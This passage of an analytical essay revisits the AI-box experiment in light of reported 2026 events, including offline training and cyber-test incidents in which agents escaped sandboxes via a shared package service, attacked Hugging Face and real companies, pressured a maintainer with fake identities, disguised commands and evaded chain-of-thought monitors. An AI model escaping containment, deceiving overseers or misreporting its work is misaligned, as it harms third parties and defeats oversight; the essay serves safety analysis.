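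Lemoine had also never promised to resist and had no power to release LaMDA, so his case isn't evidence that a model can overcome a determined refusal. It does show that text from a model much weaker than today's can lead an insider to act against his employer's wishes. It also offers some support for having a second gatekeeper, because Lemoine's managers considered his evidence and were not persuaded. An AI that needed their agreement as well as his would have stayed contained.

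### Whether anyone still builds a box

Many people now regard the games as moot because developers never tried to box their models. Datawitch, who had just lost a game as gatekeeper, pointed out in 2024 that OpenAI and Google had given their AIs internet access a few months after launching them. Another LessWrong member thought the assumption behind the game seemed a little silly in retrospect. He wrote that a company with a potentially deadly AI would obviously connect it first to the internet, and then to everyone's email, calendars and cars, to pay for the research.

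This is a fair description of what happened to the products, but developers still had a use for containment. The 2023 code sandbox contained the programs that the model wrote, though not its conversation with the user. OpenAI's early users found it useful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files, none of which needed an internet connection.

By September 2026 OpenAI was also containing models that were still in training. In October, after several incidents in which its models reached outside systems, the company announced that it had removed live internet access for all frontier models during training. It said in a statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that it had built an "offline world" of saved web pages in which the models could learn to browse and use applications. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς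 πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks before the announcement.

OpenAI did not extend the rule to its customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained that research settings differ from those in which people use its released models, because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company would keep the restriction until it felt it had adequate safeguards.

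OpenAI now tests a new model without access to the live internet and connects it to the outside world once somebody decides that it is safe enough. This is very close to the proposal that Yudkowsky's opponents defended in 2002, except that the box contains an enormous collection of web pages. The view that nobody tried to box the AI fits 2023 to 2025 much better than the end of 2026.

### Access that nobody had to be talked into

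Yudkowsky thinks reality turned out worse than his argument assumed. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, he published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster, on LessWrong. Its simplest scenario has nobody guarding a box. An AI gets onto the internet, emails an order for custom proteins to a company that makes them, and bribes or persuades someone who does not know an AI is involved to mix them.

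The online resources for his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, address the question directly. Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, helped to assemble them. MIRI's *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* answers "They won't." It says sceptics once thought nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom, and calls the idea that laboratories might box an advanced AI "rather quaint".

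Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the change to profit and competition. An AI that can read a customer's email and use the web earns more than one that can't, so companies will give it all the data they can. They argue that if one company kept its AI too constrained to act, a more reckless competitor would end up in control of the future. Vinge had similarly predicted in 1993 that competition would favour the less restricted machines.

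Yudkowsky and Soares also deny that a box would work if developers used one. In their example, an AI may talk only to Alice, who is supposed to turn its ideas into miraculous technology. She will have to take many steps that she doesn't understand, so the AI will in effect be acting through her. They say that people often mistake this for the claim that a clever enough AI could manipulate even the most paranoid gatekeeper. They think it probably could, but their point is that an AI has to affect the world to be useful, and that this makes it unsafe regardless of how anyone feels about releasing it.

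That argument concerns harm through an AI's answers, which the games excluded. It is strong for inventions that no human can check, but much weaker for a model that converts files in a sandbox. Many uses fall between an AI buried in concrete and one designing unknown technology, and have results that people can check for themselves.

The games appear only in a footnote, where Yudkowsky writes that he once bet somebody's $20 against his own $0 that he could get out, and that he won and the gatekeeper paid. This reverses the terms on his 2002 protocol page, where the AI player pays if he fails and the gatekeeper risks nothing. The difference is small for a $20 bet, although the win would be a little more impressive if the gatekeeper had money to lose. Like many of the retellings, the footnote mentions one win and neither of his two losses.

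OpenAI removed live internet access from its frontier models in training, which implies that at least some of them had had it. The page underestimated how much access developers would give AIs during training. It says that companies do not give AIs internet access while training them, and criticises them only for training on computers connected to the internet.

Some people partly blame those who argued against boxes. One LessWrong member wondered whether a strong campaign for boxing would have delayed Bing and the ChatGPT plugins by a year or two. He had also suggested a business in which developers would train a boxed AI on data with no information about people or computers, check the games and artworks it produced for anything dangerous, and then sell them.

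He expected this to be less profitable than a model that knows about people and uses the internet. Others asked whether an AI that had never heard of humans could make anything they would buy, and whether it might work out that humans existed anyway. The proposal helps explain why developers chose differently. A campaign might have won some delay, but it would have asked companies to give up most of what they could sell.

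### What OpenAI held back in 2026

Commercial value is not the only factor in whether a company releases a model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that customers would have paid for. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave Live Science the same reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*.

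OpenAI had already restricted its previous model. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the company put GPT-6 Astra on sale only a month after pausing it over safety concerns. The public version refused advanced requests about hacking. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

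GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, had even tighter restrictions. OpenAI tested it on flaws in Chrome and its V8 software that had become public that summer. The model ran code of its own choosing in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI made it refuse more of the riskier requests, which the company admitted blocks some legitimate security research, according to Infobae. Even for permitted security work, it was less useful to customers than GPT-6 Astra.

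Isolation during training was expensive as well. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting stricter security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Steven Adler, a former researcher there, had doubted that complete physical isolation would be worth the trouble, especially for a company doing it alone. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he thought a company would have to station its research teams at data centres around the world. OpenAI instead used its stored copy of the web, which was cheaper. It was not entirely alone, since Anthropic also began to restrict access.

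These decisions count against the second view if it means that developers never give up money for safety. They count less against what Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, partly because the restrictions on hacking mainly protect the public from people who would misuse the model. A box is supposed to restrain the AI itself, whatever its user wants. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example of containment, because the company was worried that the model would exceed its instructions.

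OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, only about seven weeks after deciding to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. It had criticised GPT-6.1 partly for the way it reported its work. On most tests of this kind, GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI disclosed this and said it was investigating, but released the model anyway. The published comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be a large improvement on GPT-6.1.

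No company cut off its customers' web access. OpenAI was able to disconnect models that nobody outside the company was using yet, but disconnecting the agents that subscribers paid for would have removed the product. Commercial value seems to explain quite well which models were restricted, though it cannot explain why there were any restrictions.

### Whether a superintelligence would get the same treatment

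One can also accept this history but deny that it tested Yudkowsky's claim, which was about a transhuman mind. GPT-4 with a browser was not one, and if it caused little harm, that may only be because it was too weak to cause much. In its review of the 2025 book, Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, similarly lists what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI among three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares have not conclusively settled.

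This third view is right about the original bet, because years of chatting with weaker models can't show whether a superintelligence would persuade a trained guard to release it, or whether a good box would hold it. But people on both sides had also made assumptions about human behavior, and some of those were tested. Yudkowsky's opponents told him they would keep an AI confined until it had convinced them it was Friendly. Developers who could not verify their models' goals nevertheless connected the models to the internet, citing users' wishes and the value of early experience.

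A defender can reply that developers were relaxed because the models were weak, and would take more care with a dangerous one. Anthropic's 2024 argument for releasing computer use early depended on this difference between weak and dangerous models. If the reply is correct, we would expect developers to tighten access as models improve.

In 2026 it did in some ways, as the offline training and the refusals show, but the models on sale also became more dangerous by their developer's own measure. Both GPT-6.2 models reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's risk framework. The larger one, Astra, was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for self-improvement, meaning the ability to help improve AI systems. Neither model is a superintelligence. In an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, no model successfully attacked a fully protected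 target or solved any of the fifteen hardest challenges.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer thezvi gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra had reached the self-improvement threshold, but he did not expect the extra monitoring to be enough if it mattered most. So far, developers have usually responded to rising capability by adding safeguards and selling the model. Experiments on today's models cannot show whether they would do the same with a superintelligence, because that depends on how future managers act under competitive pressure.

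### The people who approve a release

A fourth view is that the gatekeeper still exists and works for the developer. A commenter under datawitch's post argued that companies screen a new model before connecting it to the world, and that at some point a person reads its output and decides that it is fit for contact with the public. The commenter suspected that many employees believe nobody could trick them into approving the wrong model, and thought these employees were overconfident in the same way as the gatekeepers in the games.

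This is the most useful of the four reassessments, because it identifies people whom a model could influence and a real decision they make. Unlike Russell or McFadzean, they work in groups, read far more than one conversation, and can take days or weeks to decide. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about fifty pages to the model's alignment and to how well people can monitor it. The tests cover whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings, whether it deceives users, and whether it exploits a weakness left as bait. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, contributed external evaluations.

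Outside testers can also lead a developer to change a model before its release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests by SecureBio, a group that studies biological risks, in the weeks before the launch. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model, some with safeguards removed. One early version, running without the separate filters that normally block dangerous biology, rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. Earlier models tested the same way had refused such requests more reliably. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every one. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers might never have noticed the problem, but without the fix the model would have had one less layer of protection.

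However, these gatekeepers depend on the model behaving in tests as it will behave later. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. In some tests it was also better at evading monitoring of its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. Chalmers had warned that an AI could use what it knew about its observers to get out. A model could do this without asking for release, by passing the tests and so leading the staff to conclude that it was safe.

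Safety tests are less informative if dangerous models recognise them and behave well. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that the tests catch four out of five dangerous models that don't recognise them. A model that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well, the chance rises to about 6%. If all of them do, it stays at 10%, and the staff learn nothing from the tests. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra behaved well because it recognised the tests, and a safe model may also recognise a test.

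The incentives also differ from those in the games, because Yudkowsky's gatekeepers did better financially by refusing, while a company loses money by refusing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra while it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Bloomberg noted that the launch came days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public. This timing doesn't show that the fundraising or Anthropic's listing affected the decision, and OpenAI had recently withheld GPT-6.1 Astra despite the cost. But a gatekeeper who is tempted to say yes has his prize and his pride as reasons to refuse, whereas an employee with doubts about a model has to disappoint colleagues who have spent months preparing to sell it.

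The time between an outside evaluation and a model's release can be short. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, sent its first findings four days later, and got updated versions on 6 November. It delivered its final report on Friday 13 November, and OpenAI released the model the following Tuesday. The final report may have contained few surprises, because OpenAI had known about the main problem for two weeks by then and had fixed it. If the report had contained a surprise, the people deciding on the release would have had the weekend and Monday to understand it and persuade everyone else to wait.

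## Models that reached outside systems during tests in 2026

Before a company decides whether to release a model, it needs to know what the model can do. To measure hacking ability, testers usually set capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. They switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model to hack, which would hide its abilities, and rely on a sandbox to protect everyone else. In the spring and summer of 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta attacked real organisations during tests.

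The cases differ in what failed:

| Test | When | Intended internet access | What went wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test | July | None, except to install software | Agents defeated the barrier | Break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
| Anthropic's models, in the security firm Irregular's test environment | From April | None | Testers left access open by mistake | Break-ins at three organisations |
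| An OpenAI model, tested by Irregular | Reported 29 July | None | Testers left access open by mistake | Break-in at one website |
| A Meta model, tested by an outside firm | Disclosed in early August | None | Testers left access open by mistake | Break-in at one outside system |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25–28 July | Open | Agents went beyond the exercise | Attempted attacks on real people and projects, with no known harm |

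### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from a service inside OpenAI's network. Each agent was meant to work alone. Their test, ExploitGym, had 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those may have been impossible.

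The package service was the weak point. In May, an agent that lacked a file left a note there asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, until they were using the service as a message board. This was a covert channel in Lampson's sense, and because OpenAI was running many agents at once, the agents could act as one another's accomplices.

Agents also found flaws in the service, and by 26 May they had used one to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' activity then became so heavy that the service broke down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the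 next day.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a new board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Two of the three researchers worked at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third at the non-profit Redwood Research. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took a limited amount of other internal data.

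Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, after agents had broken into part of its own research systems and set off another alarm.

In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been looking for solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempts to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they expected the scorer to check that they had captured it in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received the same score.

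Impossible tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The number of agents mattered too. Wijk and colleagues put the number launched in the tens of thousands, and with so many attempts even a very unlikely escape becomes likely. If each of 20,000 agents had one chance in 10,000 of finding a way out alone, the chance that at least one would find it is

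1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

The same formula gives the risk from a gatekeeper's repeated conversations, but here an agent that found a way out could post instructions for the others.

OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The three investigators had six days on the premises and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", do much of the reading. They found that the agents under investigation had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI wrote that no tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Unless the two reports refer to different records, they disagree, which matters because monitoring depends on an accurate record of what a model did.

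The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the summer's incidents were a publicity stunt. There is much less room for that suspicion here than with Yudkowsky's experiments, whose logs he kept secret, because Hugging Face found the intruder on its own servers and announced it before OpenAI knew.

### Internet access by mistake

The Hugging Face case prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had broken into real systems. All six involved a test environment that Irregular ran. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

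In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four, its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised that the company was real, but it continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had initially reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it found evidence that the company was real.

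The newest of the three models therefore behaved best, though Anthropic warned against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents. Because most tests were properly disconnected, six runs in 141,006 is also weak evidence of how often a model would attack a real system if it could reach one.

None of the victims had reported the intrusions, and the two that Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed them. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have detected it.

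OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models, also tested in Irregular's environment, had exploited a real website whose address happened to match a fictional target's. Willison (2026), in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, noticed that the same tester appeared in both companies' accounts. By then he had created a blog category for accidental cyberattacks.

*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case, in which a model in development hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. One contractor's mistake can affect several laboratories.

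### Internet access on purpose

AISI connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It ran one exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

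Assuming each run used only one model, Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These figures are a poor estimate of how often either model misbehaves, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve its code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

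This incident came closest to the box game. The agent used text to pressure a person whose approval it needed, and it studied that person first, as Tuxedage had studied SoundLogic. But the maintainer was guarding software, not an AI, and the agent already had internet access. The maintainer also had advantages that Yudkowsky's gatekeepers lacked, including a habit of distrusting strangers' code and no duty to keep talking. One refusal is weak evidence that people can resist such pressure. AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being alert.

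AISI accepted part of the blame. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution. Yet some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior". The agents pursued the flag as instructed, but used methods their testers had not requested.

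### Whether anybody was persuaded

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents got out through a technical breach, one of the three ways out of a box. They found a way through the software and didn't have to convince anyone. The misconfigured tests had no barrier to overcome. AISI's agents were not boxed off from the internet, and none of them tried to break into AISI's own systems.

OpenAI's on-call staff could have acted as gatekeepers in June by stopping the test, but they let it continue, apparently because they didn't understand what the alarm meant. No agent had argued with them, and even a gatekeeper who could resist any argument would have made the same mistake if he had misread the alarm.

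Some persuasion took place among the agents themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because it thought the attack would do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and went ahead. Other agents refused to take part. One proposed emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access and invited the group to veto the idea, and another agent rejected it. If the group had agreed, a person outside the company would have had to decide whether to help.

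None of the cases involved harm through an AI's answers. The incidents therefore add almost nothing to what the games showed about persuasion, but they show that an AI may be able to reach outside systems without persuading anyone.

### Leaving a sandbox without leaving the company

None of this means that the models moved to somebody else's computers. A model consists of its weights, the set of numbers that training produces, and it runs on machines that hold those weights. A control program receives the model's text, runs any commands it contains in a sandbox, usually on a different machine, and sends back the results. When an agent attacks a company from its sandbox, the model is still running on the developer's hardware, and the developer can stop it.

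If a copy of the weights reached an outside machine powerful enough to run them, the developer could no longer stop the model by switching off its own computers. Copying weights is usually harder than leaving a sandbox, because developers have strong commercial reasons to guard them and can keep them on separate machines. Without copying the weights, an agent could still copy its control program to an outside computer and use stolen credentials to keep calling the model on the developer's servers. Ending the original test would not stop the agent, and the developer would have to find and cancel the credentials.

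Anthropic stated that Claude had not copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape in any of its three incidents. OpenAI locked down the weights of the main model involved by 23 July and later moved them to restricted storage. This protects the weights from then on, but only examining the machines that held them can show whether anyone had already copied them. That is worth checking because agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July.

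### Pauses and repairs

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and five days later stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. The company began separating its sandboxes more thoroughly and removing indirect routes to the internet. By October, its frontier models were training on stored web pages instead of live ones.

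OpenAI also now uses automatic monitors to read the chain of thought of its more capable models in training runs and tests that give them tools. If a monitor raises a severe alarm, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, by contrast, staff had let a test continue after tracing an alarm to it.

Some of the fixes were to the models themselves. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that they did this more often as training went on. It is now trying to teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents, and to reward them for stopping or for reporting that a task is broken. An agent that gives up on an impossible task is less likely to try to get out of its sandbox.

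Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported that Anthropic was resuming them with new rules for outside testers, and had moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) adds that the company introduced real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes. AISI ended its runs within an hour of the first alert. Internet access had been the default in these tests, and AISI staff must now justify it each time.

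METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by outsiders, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies, so the well-known cases are probably a small and unrepresentative sample.

### Sealed tests or realistic ones

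After the breaches, some security specialists concluded that hacking tests should not be sealed. In TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026), Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, argued that testers have to get as close as possible to the real threat to measure what a model can do. TNW noted that he was not neutral, since his company's mistakes had let models reach the internet.

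His argument is still good. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a model that fails in a sealed test might succeed outside. A developer who trusted the sealed result could release the model with too few safeguards. AISI also probably would not have seen an agent invent people to pressure a maintainer if its exercise had included no maintainers.

But neither the maintainer nor the companies that Claude attacked had agreed to take part. A hacking test also encourages a model to attack whatever it can reach, with the usual filters off, so it is one of the worst times to give the model open access. Viliam Lisý, a researcher at the Czech institute AIC, pointed out that researchers commonly isolate unpredictable software during tests because it gives them more control.

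Realistic tests can make an accident more likely. Testers fill their exercises with lifelike companies and websites, so a model that strays onto the real internet finds targets like those it has been attacking. Anthropic acknowledged that a model could not conclude from a realistic target alone that the exercise was over. It also thought Claude might never have used the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the test.

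A partial solution is to make the sandbox realistic and control what enters and leaves it. AISI plans detailed limits on which parts of the internet an agent can reach, and OpenAI's stored web pages serve a similar purpose. To study whether a model deceives people, testers could pay volunteers to play maintainers on a closed copy of a code-sharing site. This would cost more than using the real site and might miss things a live test would catch, but the volunteers would have consented.

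### Whether the faults can be repaired

Many of the failures were ordinary. Testers did not check whether a computer was online, companies had weak passwords, and OpenAI did not act on its own alarms. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasized gaps in monitoring and governance, which a company can close. Anthropic likewise described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model alignment, and was cautiously optimistic that better controls and further alignment work could overcome the risk.

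OpenAI has some evidence for this view. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods using what it learned from this incident, so the second result is limited evidence of how well the monitors would catch behavior it has not seen before.

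Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay in their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. The strongest evidence for this came in early July, when OpenAI repaired the package service and agents found another way out within about a day of the tests restarting. Anthropic also became less reassuring, writing in a later assessment that its checks before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity".

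Only the Hugging Face case tested whether a barrier could hold against capable agents. That barrier had an obvious weakness, the shared package service, and OpenAI was not using its best monitors, so its failure does not show that a better barrier would fail too. The misconfigured tests suggest that even disconnecting a computer, supposedly the easy part of containment, can go wrong. Anthropic and a specialist security firm both believed that their test machines were offline, and for about three months neither noticed that they weren't.

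The agents should also have been easy to catch, because they crashed the service they were exploiting and discussed the attack in plain English. One of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. That may be too gloomy, but a more capable model could well leave fewer signs, which would give a laboratory less time to repair whatever had let it out.
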